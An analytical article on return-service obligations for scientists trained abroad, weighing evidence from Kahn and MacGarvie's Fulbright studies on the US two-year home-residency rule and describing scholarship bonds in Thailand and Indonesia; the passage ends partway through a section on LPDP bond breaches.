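# Do return-service obligations build research capacity in home countries?

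## Return-service obligations and how research capacity is measured

A return-service obligation is a condition of a scholarship, grant or visa that requires someone who trains abroad to go home afterwards, and often to work there for a set number of years. Governments use such conditions because many of the people they want back do not return. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013) cites figures showing that 62% of the foreign scientists and engineers who earned US doctorates in 2002 were still in the United States in 2007. The five-year stay rate was 81% for Indians and 92% for Chinese.

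Return obligations are common but far from universal. Todua (2017), in *Financing Education Abroad*, searched the web in early 2015 and found 76 government-funded programmes in middle- and low-income countries that pay for study abroad. Students were required to return by 28 of the 51 scholarship programmes (54.9%) and two of the 25 loan programmes. Todua cites an earlier worldwide count in which 25% of scholarship programmes had this requirement. Todua's count gives Brazil's large scholarship programme the same weight as a small loan scheme in Mauritius, so it is a poor guide to how many students are under an obligation.

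In science, the usual aim of return-service obligations is to build research capacity, a country's lasting ability to do research. This ability depends on people, posts, money, equipment, leadership and ties to researchers elsewhere.

### Four instruments

A scholarship bond is a return-service obligation with a financial penalty. It binds the scholar and sometimes a guarantor. Thailand's government science and technology scholarships, run by the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA), carry one. NSTDA's *Four Pathways to Study Science & Technology at World's Best Universities* explains that scholars sign a contract before they leave, return when they graduate, and report to a designated agency, university or public institute. The minimum service typically matches the length of the scholarship. Anyone who breaks the contract repays all the money with interest.

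Other Thai contracts are harsher. The civil-service scholarship described in the University of Groningen's *Royal Thai Government Scholarship Program* requires recipients to work for twice as long as they studied or repay three times the money. The science scholarship has also produced some very long terms. *How Should Government Scholarship Students Plan Their Lives* (2026), from the news outlet Thairath, describes Wisarut Pinrod, who won the science scholarship in 2008 and studied on it from his first degree to his doctorate. He owes 22 years of work, roughly double the nine to ten years that NSTDA now gives for that course of study. Buying himself out after three years' service would have cost 45 million baht. He plans to work until the obligation ends, when he will be 52.

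The US home-residency requirement works through visas and creates no debt. It applies to some exchange visitors on J visas. According to the U.S. Department of State's *9 FAM 41.63 Notes* (2010) and the University of Texas at Austin's *Home residency requirement*, visitors can be subject to it if they receive money from the US government or their own government, are in a field on the list of skills their home country needs, or come for graduate medical training. Visitors from countries removed from the skills list in December 2024 are no longer subject to the requirement because of the list, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *212e*, but may still be subject to it on the other grounds.

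The eCFR's *Certain former exchange visitors* bars these people from getting an immigrant visa or an H, K or L visa (H covers temporary workers and L covers transfers within a company) until they have spent a total of two years in their country of nationality or last residence, unless they get a waiver. A scientist who moves to Canada instead is hardly in breach, since they owe nothing and only remain barred from those visas. The rule does not require any research during the two years at home.

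A repatriation programme pays scientists who are already abroad to move home. Kahn and MacGarvie mention Chinese schemes that top up salaries or fund research, and an Argentine fund, RAICES, that helps with the moving costs of people who return for good. Scientists have no obligation until they accept the offer. How long they must then stay, and any penalty for leaving early, depend on the job or grant contract.

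A government or funder that supports a diaspora network might pay for joint projects, visits, or just a directory that puts researchers abroad in touch with colleagues in their country of origin. This support does not bind anyone for any period, and members who lose interest can let the tie lapse without penalty.

### Coming home, and why

Programme reports tend to merge three questions: whether people came home, whether the obligation brought them home, and whether research there grew as a result. The Thai scheme is a good example because it has unusually full records on the first question. NSTDA's *Government Science & Technology Scholarship Support Program* (2026) lists 5,850 awards up to July 2026, with 4,385 graduates and 69 breaches of contract (1.2% of awards).

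Compliance is probably very high, but that 1.2% is a share of everyone who ever won an award, including 1,180 people who are still studying or have yet to start and 182 who did not accept. Excluding them raises the rate to about 1.5%. NSTDA places each of the 4,385 graduates in a region of Thailand. The scheme dates from 1990, and some of its early scholars must have retired or moved on, so these figures seem to record where graduates were posted rather than where they are now. The graduates also include 527 who took their degrees in Thailand and so did not have to return from abroad.

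These figures don't measure whether return-service obligations caused anyone to return. A Thai chemist who would have gone home anyway still counts as a success for the bond. There is some suggestive evidence that return rules do bring people home. World Bank economist David McKenzie reports in the bank's *The impact of studying abroad* that he and John Gibson found many highly skilled people in Papua New Guinea who appeared to have returned from Australia because of a two-year return rule. Few of them seem to have left again.

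For a long time, there was almost no evidence on whether return-service obligations increased research in home countries. In *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2012) studied the US programme that pays for foreign graduate students and obliges them to spend two years at home afterwards. They found no formal evaluation of it from before 2005, and the 2005 evaluation was a survey about international understanding. They wrote that little was known about whether any such sponsorship of US graduate study had improved research in the students' home countries. Sponsorship may not improve research, since a scholar can fully meet the obligation and do hardly any, and Thairath reports that some Thai returnees found no post that matched their field.

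### Measures of research capacity

There is no agreed way to measure what a returning scientist adds. In *Measuring the outcome and impact of research capacity strengthening initiatives*, Pulford, Price and colleagues (2020) collected 668 indicators from 32 publications and reports. Of these, 265 measured outputs, which a programme controls directly, such as how many people it trains in academic writing. Another 400 measured outcomes, which are changes reasonably attributable to the programme, such as how many papers those people then publish. The other three measured impacts, which are longer-term changes such as fewer deaths from a disease.

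Only six of the 400 outcome indicators came with a measure that was clearly defined, sensitive to change and tied to a time period. One was the number of competitive grants won per year. Many of the others, such as "Evidence of brain drain or not", were closer to topics than to measures. Cole, Boyd and colleagues had already noted that evaluations of health research programmes commonly document activities and outputs.

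Six measures come up again and again in studies of returning scientists, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Years at home | Presence, and compliance with the obligation | Whether the person does any research |
| Papers | Published work | Who led the work, and articles in local journals that international databases leave out |
| Last-authored papers | Leadership of a group, in most laboratory sciences | The early years after return, and fields that list authors alphabetically |
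| Grants won | Success in competition for money | Whether the grant adds to the country's total or comes out of a neighbour's share |
| Colleagues' output | Spillover, the change in local colleagues' work | Help that never leads to a paper |
| Students trained | The supply of new researchers | Whether they stay in research, or in the country |

Publication counts get most of the attention, mainly because the data exist. The economist Paula Stephan objected to this in a published response to the Fulbright study, *Comment on "The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation"* (2012). She thought it fairly obvious that the spread of knowledge that improves health, farming and education is worth more to a poor country than four or five articles in second-rank journals. Kahn and MacGarvie partly agree, accepting that teaching, advising students and consulting for industry can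 all contribute to knowledge at home without producing a citable article.

### The net gain from one award

A simple sum helps to keep these things apart. For one award,

G = Y × (q + s − d)

G is the net gain to research at home, and Y is the number of extra years at home that the obligation causes. For each of those years, q is the person's own research contribution at home, s is the spillover to colleagues, and d is what the person would have contributed from abroad, for instance by writing papers with former colleagues or taking on students from home. q, s and d need a common unit, and papers, though an imperfect measure, will do for an illustration.

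Suppose a bond runs for six years and the scholar would have spent four of them at home anyway. Y is then two, because the bond adds only two years. If she writes two papers a year at home, her colleagues write one more a year because of her, and she would have contributed one a year from abroad, then G = 2 × (2 + 1 − 1), or four papers. If she instead joins a department with no working laboratory, so that q falls to 0.5 and s to zero, then G = 2 × (0.5 + 0 − 1), or minus one. The country loses a paper by bringing her home, even though she complied fully with the bond.

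Y can also extend beyond the end of the term if people settle, as the returnees in Papua New Guinea seem to have done. G covers only the effect of the obligation. It compares an award with the obligation to the same award without it, so the value of the training itself mostly cancels out.

A return-service obligation may change the training itself. Stephan suggests that students who know they must leave may invest less in research skills, and that professors may invest less in students whose money comes from elsewhere. Either would lower q. The value of G for the same person can also depend on whether it counts papers or their use at home. Kahn and MacGarvie found that scientists who returned to poorer countries published fewer papers than similar scientists without a return rule, but that each paper drew more citations at home.

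The formula does not count the loss of applicants deterred by the obligation. Stephan points out that strong students may turn down a Fulbright award, or never apply, because of the return rule. The 182 Thais who did not accept their scholarships might be part of a similar loss, if the bond was their reason. The figures do not include people who never applied.

### Separating cause from selection

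Estimating Y requires knowing what people would have done without an obligation, which nobody observes. Comparing people with and without an obligation runs into selection bias, meaning that the two groups already differed before the obligation had any effect. People who want to go home have little reason to mind a return rule, and if they apply in greater numbers, a simple comparison will overstate the rule's effect on return. For research output, the bias could go in either direction. Stephan notes that Fulbright students might be weaker than others because strong candidates stay away, or stronger because committees choose them on merit.

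A matched comparison pairs each person under the obligation with a similar person who is free of it. Kahn and MacGarvie did this for 249 Fulbright recipients. For each recipient, they looked for another foreign student who had finished the same doctoral programme in the same year and, where possible, had the same adviser and came from the same region. They excluded anyone whose thesis acknowledgements showed foreign government funding.

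Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe and match on. Stephan points out that in an earlier version of the data, 90 of the 244 Fulbright recipients came from Mexico, but only nine of the controls did. In a World Bank post, McKenzie raises broader doubts. The comparison assumes that Fulbright students could have studied abroad without the award. It also matches on few variables, and some of them, such as university rank, might result from the award. Above all, people may decide whether to apply based on how much they want to go home, which no database records. That objection seems the hardest to overcome.

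An instrumental variable changes a person's chance of, for example, studying abroad, but affects the outcome in no other way. McKenzie's example is a study by Matthias Parey and Fabian Waldinger of Erasmus, the European student exchange scheme, which spread slowly and unevenly through German universities. Whether a department had places often depended on which professors had contacts abroad. That affected students' chances of going, but presumably didn't affect their careers in any other way. Parey and Waldinger found that a year abroad raised the likelihood of working abroad soon after graduation by 15 percentage points. The estimate applies only to students who went because of the scheme, and it is invalid if the availability of places affected where they worked in some other way. The result also suggests, awkwardly for funders, that a bond may partly be offsetting the scholarship's own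 effect of making recipients more likely to work abroad.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a policy reached with the change in a group it did not reach. If departments that gain a returnee go from 10 papers a year to 16, while similar departments without one go from 10 to 13, the estimated effect is three papers a year. This estimate is reliable only if output in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a concern if returnees pick departments whose output is already rising.

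For the Fulbright case McKenzie would have preferred a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, here the applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly missed. (This would measure the scholarship and the return rule together, since the near misses get neither.)

### What emigration does to the country of origin

Bonds make most sense if a scientist abroad is a loss to the home country. It has become easier to judge how far that is true. *Brain drain or brain gain* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, concentrated on studies with causal designs. Emigration does direct harm because skilled people take their skills with them. When workers from the EU's new eastern members gained access to western labour markets, labour costs at home rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, though both effects faded as firms adjusted. In Italy,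 a large rise in the emigration of young skilled people cut the creation of new firms by 4.8%.

However, the prospect of leaving can lead more people to train than ever leave. The best-known case is nursing in the Philippines after the United States expanded its visas for nurses in 2000. A difference-in-differences study estimated that nine nurses were newly licensed for each additional nurse who moved abroad. The raw totals for 2000 to 2006 give a lower ratio of about four to one (113,775 new licences against 26,835 departures), which is still a large net gain. Something similar happened in Indian computing when the US admitted more software workers. The review also finds causal evidence that emigration benefits home countries through money sent home, trade and investment, and the transfer of knowledge. For instance, a 1% rise in emigration from European countries, following changes in mobility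 law, led to 0.64% more patent applications at home over the next two years.

It is less certain how much of this applies to research. The training effect depends on colleges that can add places quickly. McKenzie, who co-wrote the review, says in the World Bank's *How does high skilled emigration affect countries of origin* that the effect is much less likely where medical schools have fixed quotas. Doctoral training in a specialised science seems closer to the medical schools than to the nursing colleges, because it needs supervisors and laboratories that a country may not have.

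The evidence on scientists themselves is thinner, and it suggests spillovers. Batista and colleagues cite a study in which the return of a US-trained African scientist raised output by 12% among colleagues who had never left. In Pacific countries, returnees had no more direct research impact than similar people who had stayed, yet they were the main source of research knowledge from abroad. Knowledge can also reach home countries through networks without anyone moving back, which is a reason not to set d at zero. The review also counts the Fulbright citation research as causal evidence, although McKenzie had earlier called its matching "not very convincing".

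Batista and colleagues conclude that governments should try to increase the benefits of emigration, partly by removing barriers to return, rather than aim to restrict it. They also say the biggest gaps in the research concern which policies work in countries of origin. Most of the studies they review examine the effects of a change in people's opportunities to leave, such as a new visa quota, so they do not test what happens when a funder requires people to return.

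## The United States two-year rule and Fulbright scientists

The US home-residency requirement has come closest to providing such a test. In a series of papers, the economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie compared fellows of the Fulbright Foreign Student Program with similar foreign scientists who were free to stay. The programme is part of a scheme Congress created in 1946 to increase mutual understanding between Americans and people in other countries. By 2009, the programme had brought 128,146 students to US graduate schools, according to *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation in Science* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2012). In a survey of people who held awards between 1980 and 2000, only 31% had studied natural sciences or engineering.

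### What section 212(e) requires

The home-residency requirement is section 212(e) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which Congress amended in 1970 and 1976. Fulbright fellows are subject to it because they receive government funding. A physicist whose US university pays her from its own money is subject to it only if physics is on the skills list for her country.

The Code of Federal Regulations lists the visas that the two-year rule bars, and the list does not include student visas or the O visa for people of extraordinary ability. A fellow could therefore return to the United States to study before completing the two years, and a scientist with an outstanding record might be able to return to work.

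Fellows can also put off leaving. Under the 2008 rules that Kahn and MacGarvie describe, a fellow could stay in the United States for up to five years after the PhD, with two years as a postdoctoral researcher and up to three more in practical training. The two years at home did not have to be consecutive, and Kahn and MacGarvie thought a fellow could even build them up from summers and semesters at home while holding a US postdoc. The current regulation counts only time after exchange-visitor status ends, which seems to rule this out for anyone still on a J visa. Years at international organisations such as the United Nations also count as years at home, which helps economists more than chemists.

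Anyone who wants to avoid the rule altogether needs a waiver. The home government can state that it has no objection, which may work for students it sponsored but almost never works for Fulbright fellows funded by the US government. A US agency can request a waiver for a scientist whose departure would harm its interests and the public's, though experts told Kahn and MacGarvie that such waivers are rare. The other grounds are fear of persecution at home over race, religion or political opinion, and exceptional hardship to a spouse or child who is a US citizen or permanent resident. Separation from family does not by itself count as exceptional hardship. Doctors can also qualify by working in places that are short of medical staff.

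Because of the no-objection route, the strictness of the rule in practice depends on who funded the student. A government that sponsored its own student can help to release her later, but the home government of a US-funded Fulbright fellow has almost no control over how strictly the rule applies.

### The 244 pairs

Kahn and MacGarvie took names from the Fulbright directories for 1993 to 1996 and kept people who had completed a science or engineering PhD at the university listed. A searcher then had 20 minutes to find each person online. The usual sources were CVs, LinkedIn pages and conference programmes.

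Kahn and MacGarvie paired each of 244 Fulbright fellows with a control, a similar foreign student who had no apparent obligation to go home. They looked first for a student with the same adviser who had graduated in the same year, then for one with that adviser who had graduated up to three years earlier or later, and finally for one with a different adviser who had graduated in the same field and year. They followed both groups until 2007, for an average of between nine and ten years per person.

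Matching on adviser is the best feature of this design, because professors tend to apply their own standards when choosing students. Two students accepted by the same professor probably had similar promise, or at least more similar than two foreign students picked at random.

The matching is weakest on country of origin. Besides the surplus of Mexican fellows, the sample has 19 Portuguese fellows but only two Portuguese controls. China, India, South Korea and Taiwan supplied 58 of the controls and none of the fellows. Stephan points out that these four were the largest sources of foreign PhD students in the United States, so the sample does not represent foreign students in general.

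### Time at home

Fellows spent 63.9% of their observed years after the PhD in their home countries, while controls spent 27.9%. The controls look fairly typical in their willingness to stay in the United States. They spent about 65% of their time there, and in a much larger group of foreign students who received doctorates in 1998, 67% were in the United States in 2003.

Most fellows obeyed the rule, but 23.4% had no recorded time in their home countries. This group includes the 12.3% of all fellows who seem never to have left the United States, and the rest of the group went to third countries. Some people in this group may have met the requirement through short stays at home that left no trace online.

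Differences in country mix explain some of the gap in time at home, since Chinese and Indian scientists were especially likely to stay in the United States, but they can't explain all of it. Even if the 58 controls from China, India, South Korea and Taiwan had spent no time at home, the other 186 would have averaged about 37% of their time there (assuming each person had a similar number of observed years), which still leaves a gap of 27 percentage points.

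Comparing fellows with people who were free to stay may exaggerate the Fulbright rule's effect on Mexicans, who were 38% of the fellows. Kahn and MacGarvie found few Mexican controls because the Mexican government was paying for most of the country's other students in the United States, and governments that pay often require students to return. A Mexican who missed out on a Fulbright might therefore have had another return-service obligation.

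Students who hope to go home may also be more likely to apply, as McKenzie objected, and Kahn and MacGarvie acknowledge that Fulbright commissions may avoid very promising candidates who seem unlikely to make their careers at home. Fellows spent about six of their nine observed years at home, although the rule required only two, which is consistent with some selection of this kind. Some fellows must have either settled after a return they had not wanted or meant to go home all along. Both probably happened, but the data do not show in what proportions.

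McKenzie would have preferred a study of near misses, the applicants who narrowly missed selection, but that method also has limits. In his 2011 World Bank post, he describes such a study by Oosterbeek and Webbink of a Dutch scholarship for graduate study abroad. They compared 51 students just above the cut-off with 25 just below it, and found that studying abroad made people 30 percentage points more likely to live outside the Netherlands early in their careers. McKenzie considers the approach sound but the sample too small for many of the usual checks. Fulbright is far larger, but it selects fellows country by country, so a similar study would have to pool many small competitions. It would also need to account for near misses who found other funding that also required them to return home.

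### Papers and leadership

Going home seems to have made little difference to the average fellow's research output. After adjusting for papers published up to the year after the PhD, Kahn and MacGarvie estimate that fellows published about 6% fewer papers and 20% fewer last-authored papers than controls, and received 13% fewer citations. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect. For total papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% fewer to 19% more.

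Adjusting for early papers is meant to compare people of equal ability, but it may hide some of the return rule's effect. A student who expects to go home to a job without research may put less effort into publishing the thesis, so the number of early papers may partly result from the rule. Without the adjustment, the gap in total papers is about 22%, again not statistically significant.

The average also combines very different results for poor and rich countries. The table gives Kahn and MacGarvie's estimates for fellows relative to controls, by the home country's world rank in GDP per capita. These estimates do not adjust for early papers, but adjusting for them produced effects of similar size.

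| Home country's income rank | Time at home | All papers | Last-authored papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | +275% | −50% | −82% |
| Median | +151% | −34% | −59% |
| 75th percentile | +79% | −17% (not significant) | −18% (not significant) |
| 90th percentile | +49% | −5% (not significant) | +21% (not significant) |

The rule's effect on where people lived was largest in the countries where research suffered most. For fellows from countries at the 25th percentile, the drop in last-authored papers is especially worrying, because building research capacity requires people who can lead a group. Kahn and MacGarvie report that total citations for these fellows also fell by 86%, although the coefficients in their main regression table imply a fall of about 69%.

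The contrast between rich and poor countries is statistically significant for first-authored papers, last-authored papers and citations, but not for total papers. The large number of Mexican fellows does not seem to explain this contrast. They resembled fellows from other countries with similar incomes on seven of the eight measures of output, and did better on the eighth, citations to first-authored papers. Kahn and MacGarvie infer that the losses for fellows from other middle-income countries may be larger than those in the table.

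With the adjustment for early papers, fellows produced 120% more papers than controls with an author in the home country, 37% fewer with an author in the United States, and 65% more with authors in both. Part of the increase in home-country papers reflects the fellow's own address. But the number of papers with a home-country author at another institution also roughly doubled, which suggests that fellows were working with local scientists at other institutions.

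Papers with a home-country author are the closest measure in these data of G, the net gain to research at home. They include papers that a scientist abroad writes with colleagues at home, so they also count part of d, what the person would have contributed from a distance. The increase in these papers did not vary significantly with the home country's income. Fellows from poor countries could therefore publish half as much as they otherwise would, and their home countries could still end up with more research. The increase is the best evidence in the chapter that the rule builds capacity, provided that the fellows would not have gone home anyway.

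### The effect of location

Fellows from poor countries might publish less because they were weaker researchers to begin with, or because research is harder in a poor country. Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, tried to separate these explanations by using the return rule as an instrumental variable for where a scientist lives. They found that living outside the United States had a large negative effect for countries with low income per person, but found no effect for countries with high income.

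An earlier draft of the same paper, *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2008), uses a slightly smaller sample of 223 pairs. It estimates that living in a country with median income, rather than in the United States, cuts a scientist's annual number of papers by 57%, first-authored papers by 62%, and papers in high-impact journals by about 80%. The estimates imply that total papers fall by about 75% in a country at the 25th percentile of income, but by only 8% at the 90th, which is not statistically significant.

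These effects are larger than expected given the study's design. In a direct comparison, without the instrument, scientists outside the United States published about 30% fewer papers a year. With the instrument, the average gap grew to 54%. Removing selection would be expected to shrink the gap, since part of it could arise because the best researchers get and accept US job offers. Kahn and MacGarvie call the larger gap the most perplexing aspect of their results. One possible explanation is that fellows were somewhat weaker than controls in ways that matching did not capture. Fellows had slightly fewer papers before graduation, though not significantly so, and Kahn and MacGarvie caution that the true losses may be smaller than their estimates.

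Stephan suggests that a return rule may reduce investment in training, which raises a more basic problem. If so, Fulbright status would affect research through training as well as location, and using it as an instrument for location would attribute some of the harm from reduced training to location. Early papers can't solve this, because they would also reflect the lower investment. Stephan concludes that the Fulbright comparison cannot isolate the effect of a country's research resources, even if fellows and controls started with equal ability.

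The instrument can also produce unstable estimates when there are few papers to count. In the 2008 draft, living abroad in a rich country reduces last-authored papers by about 75%, just short of conventional statistical significance. In the 2012 chapter, fellows from equally rich countries had 21% more last-authored papers than controls, which was also not significant. Only 23% of the scientists in the 2008 draft had ever been a last author. Both studies find that rich countries do little harm to total output, but their results on last authorship in rich countries are too unstable to use.

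In the 2008 draft, Kahn and MacGarvie also estimated each scientist's chance of living abroad from characteristics such as early publications and the home country's income. The loss of papers was largest among scientists who seemed likely to stay in the United States and close to zero among those who seemed likely to leave anyway. This counts against a return rule, because the people whose behaviour it changes are those who would otherwise have stayed. A rule can have a high compliance rate and a small average loss of papers simply because many of the scientists under it would have gone home anyway.

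### Citations at home

A returned scientist's paper may be worth more to the home country than one the same person would write in the United States, if people at home are more likely to use it. Kahn and MacGarvie's 2013 draft on knowledge diffusion tested whether they are, using 249 pairs (the original 244 plus five more) and counting citations from papers whose contact author was in the scientist's home country.

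Fellows received 113% more home-country citations per paper than controls. The figure was about 222% for fellows from countries below the 75th percentile of income, and about 280% for fellows from countries that published relatively few papers per person in the fellow's field. For fellows from rich or scientifically strong countries, the estimates were positive but not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups of countries was also not significant, so it is less certain than the effect in the poorer or scientifically weaker countries.

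Fellows from poorer countries received about 150% more home citations than controls from similar countries, without any adjustment for the number of papers each scientist wrote. Any drop in the number of papers they published therefore did not cancel out their higher citations per paper.

Kahn and MacGarvie checked several other explanations. They excluded journals that focused on the scientist's own region, and then excluded agricultural and environmental scientists, whose subjects may be more local. They also adjusted for how often each person had cited work from home as a student, which might indicate an early interest in the home country's research. The result held each time. But when they adjusted for where people lived, most of the fellows' advantage disappeared, which suggests that it came from being at home. The advantage also grew with time since the PhD, as one would expect if scientists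 gradually became known to their colleagues.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret because home-country citations were rare. The averages in the draft imply about 1,300 of them across all 498 scientists, or fewer than three each, compared with about 18,000 from the United States. Tripling such a small number is a real change, but it does not transform a country's science. Citations may also reflect acquaintance as much as use, since people tend to cite those they meet at local conferences.

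Fellows also cited work from their home countries far more than controls did, and those from countries that published little in their field cited US work about 19% less. For fellows as a whole, citations to US work began to fall about nine years after the PhD. Fellows seem to have moved towards problems that mattered at home and, where local science was weak, to have stopped following some work elsewhere. Kahn and MacGarvie suggest that return rules for poorer countries should come with help to keep up with research, such as cheaper journal subscriptions and conference travel grants.

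### An old cohort

These scientists received their PhDs between 1991 and 2005, and the publication and citation data stop in 2007. Many of the countries they returned to now have much stronger universities, and working with colleagues abroad has become easier, so the penalty for going home may well have shrunk, at least in middle-income countries.

A return rule may also bring home fewer people than it once did. Kahn and MacGarvie (2018), in *The Impact of Permanent Residency Delays for STEM PhDs*, examined why a falling share of foreign graduates was staying in the United States. According to a Cato Institute brief on that work, both the rapid improvement of science in students' home countries and US limits on immigrants from each country discourage them from staying. If more graduates leave without any obligation, the rule adds fewer years at home, which reduces Y in the formula for net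 gain.

The sample also covers only some of the people subject to section 212(e). It includes people who finished science or engineering doctorates on US fellowships, but no visiting researchers who came after earning a PhD elsewhere, no trainee doctors, and nobody who was subject to the rule only because of the skills list.

### The December 2024 skills list

That last gap matters because the skills list is the part of the rule that has changed. In December 2024 the State Department issued a revised list that dropped China, India, South Korea, Brazil and other countries. The change was retroactive, so it also freed people from those countries who were already under the requirement because of the old list.

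The other grounds for the two-year requirement still apply, so only some exchange visitors benefit. An Indian chemist whose US university paid for her visit from its own funds can now apply for an H visa without first spending two years in India. If she held a Fulbright award funded by the US government, she must still meet the requirement. The same is true of a Brazilian doctor who came for graduate medical training, and of people from countries that remain on the list who work in a field listed for their country.

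The Fulbright studies are almost no guide to the effects of this change. None of the 244 fellows came from China, India, South Korea or Brazil, although 62 of the controls did. The fellows were also subject to the rule because of their funding, and the revision did not change that part of the rule. Someone who accepts a government award has agreed to go home in exchange for money, whereas a visitor covered by the skills list may have received nothing from either government. The two groups probably differ in how much they want to go home and how hard they try to get a waiver.

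The December 2024 revision could make a better study possible. Researchers could compare return rates before and after the revision for exchange visitors from countries that left the list and visitors in the same fields from countries that stayed on it. Because the change was retroactive, it also applied to people who had chosen their visas under the old rules, which would reduce selection at application. The comparison would work only if return rates in the two groups of countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. That is doubtful because the countries that left the list include China and South Korea, where research has grown quickly.

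### Whether to keep the rule

The strongest evidence against the rule is that scientists from poorer countries who were subject to it published about half as many papers as similar scientists who were free to stay, and led far fewer. In the same World Bank post, McKenzie says the results amount to forced return being "a career killer", despite his doubts about the matching. The rule also applies equally to a biologist with a new laboratory and one who can find only clerical work. Stephan thinks there are far better ways to improve science, in the United States or abroad.

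Repeal would have benefits in the United States too. The Cato Institute brief argues that immigration limits reduce the supply of researchers to innovative firms in the fields where demand for them seems greatest. A two-year bar on work visas could have a similar but smaller effect, since Fulbright fellows made up only about 1% of foreign graduate students in 2008–09. The review by Batista and colleagues shows that a scientist who stays abroad is not necessarily a loss to the home country.

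One argument for keeping the rule is that it has a large effect on where people live, even after a generous allowance for differences between fellows and controls. Home countries ended up with more papers by local authors and, in the poorer ones, more citations from local scientists. Publication counts also omit much of what fellows did. Kahn and MacGarvie note that many held senior positions in government agencies and international bodies. The programme is also meant to build ties between countries, which is hard if most of its graduates stay in the United States.

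Home governments might also contribute less to the Fulbright programme if their graduates were free to stay abroad. In 1990 the German government provided 71.4% of the budget of its joint Fulbright commission with the United States, and Japan provided 62%. This argument is weakest for poorer countries, where the rule has its largest effects, because they generally paid less than 10%. But their contributions can grow, as in 2005, when Pakistan's Higher Education Commission and the US aid agency began a $90 million expansion that made Pakistan's Fulbright programme the largest in the world.

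On balance, the evidence supports a return rule more strongly for publicly funded students from poorer countries than for visitors covered only by the skills list. The funded students accepted public money on known terms, and their home countries appear to gain research they would not otherwise have had. Visitors covered only by the skills list made no such agreement about funding, and no comparable evidence shows that requiring them to return helps their countries. For students from rich countries, the rule seems to do little harm and little good. For the funded group, the most useful reform may be to pay for research during the two years at home. A small grant, with travel and journal access, would directly address the loss of research output and would cost much less than the doctorate the funder has already paid for.

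## Scholarship bonds in Indonesia and Singapore

A government that uses a scholarship bond can ask for its money back if a student never comes home. The US government cannot do this with Fulbright fellows, though it can withhold visas from those who never go home. Some governments want more bonds. In September 2026 the education minister of the Bahamas, Chester Cooper, said he hoped to reintroduce bonded scholarships so that students would come home and work for the government or another approved employer. Cooper once held such a scholarship and had to work for as many years as he had studied overseas, according to The Tribune's *Govt seeks return of bonded scholarships* (2026). The plan is still under consideration.

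Indonesia already runs a much larger scheme through its Endowment Fund for Education Agency (LPDP), part of the Ministry of Finance. LPDP pays for master's degrees and doctorates in Indonesia and abroad. In a statement on 25 February 2026, LPDP (2026) reported 58,444 degree scholars since 2013. Its alumni grew from about 11,000 in 2019 to about 33,000 in 2025.

### How the LPDP bond works

An LPDP scholar who studies abroad must return to Indonesia within 90 days of graduating. They must then contribute there for at least twice the length of their studies, according to the December 2025 version of the scholars' guide (LPDP, 2025). A two-year master's degree therefore requires at least four years of service, and a four-year doctorate at least eight. NSTDA's typical term in Thailand is half as long. LPDP scholars who study in Indonesia owe the same service, starting when they finish. The service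 clause does not mention research, so a chemist could apparently fulfil it by working in a bank.

The obligation used to be a year longer. LPDP's *Pedoman Umum Calon Penerima Beasiswa, Penerima Beasiswa, dan Alumni Tahun 2024* (2024) set it at twice the study period plus one year, and *LPDP awardees split over policy to return back to Indonesia* (Indra and Arbi, 2024) still reported that figure in November 2024. An LPDP help page dated 17 March 2025 (LPDP, 2025) gives only twice the study period, so LPDP seems to have dropped the extra year between November 2024 and March 2025. It had certainly done so by December 2025, when the new guide replaced the 2024 one.

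LPDP's *Alumni* web page still gave the longer period in July 2026, as did two entries in the new guide's table of sanctions. The extra year may still apply to people who signed contracts earlier. Their agreements stay in force unless they conflict with the new guide, and a contract for an extra year might not conflict with a guide that sets only a minimum. Someone with a two-year master's degree could owe four years or five, depending on when they signed.

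LPDP allows several kinds of work abroad during the service period. Civil servants, soldiers, police officers and employees of state-owned companies may take foreign postings, as may employees of private firms if the firm's Indonesian office sends them. Alumni may also work for international organisations that Indonesia belongs to, and LPDP's examples include the World Bank and FIFA, the world football body. The list does not include foreign universities or research institutes, although LPDP can agree special programmes with partners.

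Researchers usually need temporary permission instead. A new graduate can spend up to two years on an internship or research abroad, but must apply within 60 days of graduating and promise to return if the government needs their expertise. Someone with a master's degree can get written consent to take a doctorate. LPDP also permits postdoctoral posts, but sets their length according to a letter from the Indonesian state university or government body where the applicant works. This suits a lecturer on leave, but a new PhD with no job at home seems to have nobody to write the letter and might have to rely on the two-year option. People who go straight from study to a postdoc abroad start their service period only when they return to Indonesia, so the postdoc delays their service without shortening it.

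LPDP's *Tahapan Penindakan Alumni Tidak Mengabdi* (2025) sets out what happens to graduates who stay away:

1. LPDP checks where the graduate is 90 days after graduation.
2. If they are abroad, it sends a letter asking them to confirm where they are within 14 days.
3. It then sends a warning to return, with 30 days to answer. If it hears nothing, it sends a second warning with another 30 days.
4. It takes a statement from anyone who replies and asks them to sign the record.
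5. If the graduate still does not return, LPDP orders them to repay the scholarship and bars them from its future programmes.
6. It sends a bill with a 30-day deadline, and hands unpaid debts to the state's debt collectors.

A graduate who ignores every letter could receive the repayment order about five and a half months after graduating. Graduates who return before the warning expires can send proof of their return and presumably owe nothing, but returning after the order is issued does not cancel it.

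The debt covers all study funds, according to LPDP's *Sanksi Bagi Alumni yang Tidak Memenuhi Masa Pengabdian 2n* (2025), and LPDP's head, Sudarto, has said it can include interest. The scholarship is in effect a loan that the government forgives in return for service. A graduate with a high enough salary abroad can repay it and stay there, so the bond is probably weakest for people with the best foreign offers. The Thai civil-service contract makes leaving much more expensive because it requires triple repayment.

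### Who broke the bond

On 23 February 2026, Sudarto told reporters that LPDP had examined perhaps more than 600 scholars and ordered eight to repay, with another 36 cases in progress. VOI's Indonesian news report *LPDP Finds 44 Awardees Violating Provisions, Eight People Must Return Funds* counted all 44 cases as violations. But three days later, VOI's *LPDP Checks 36 Alumni Who Are Allegedly Violating Commitment to Service* described the 36 as still under examination.

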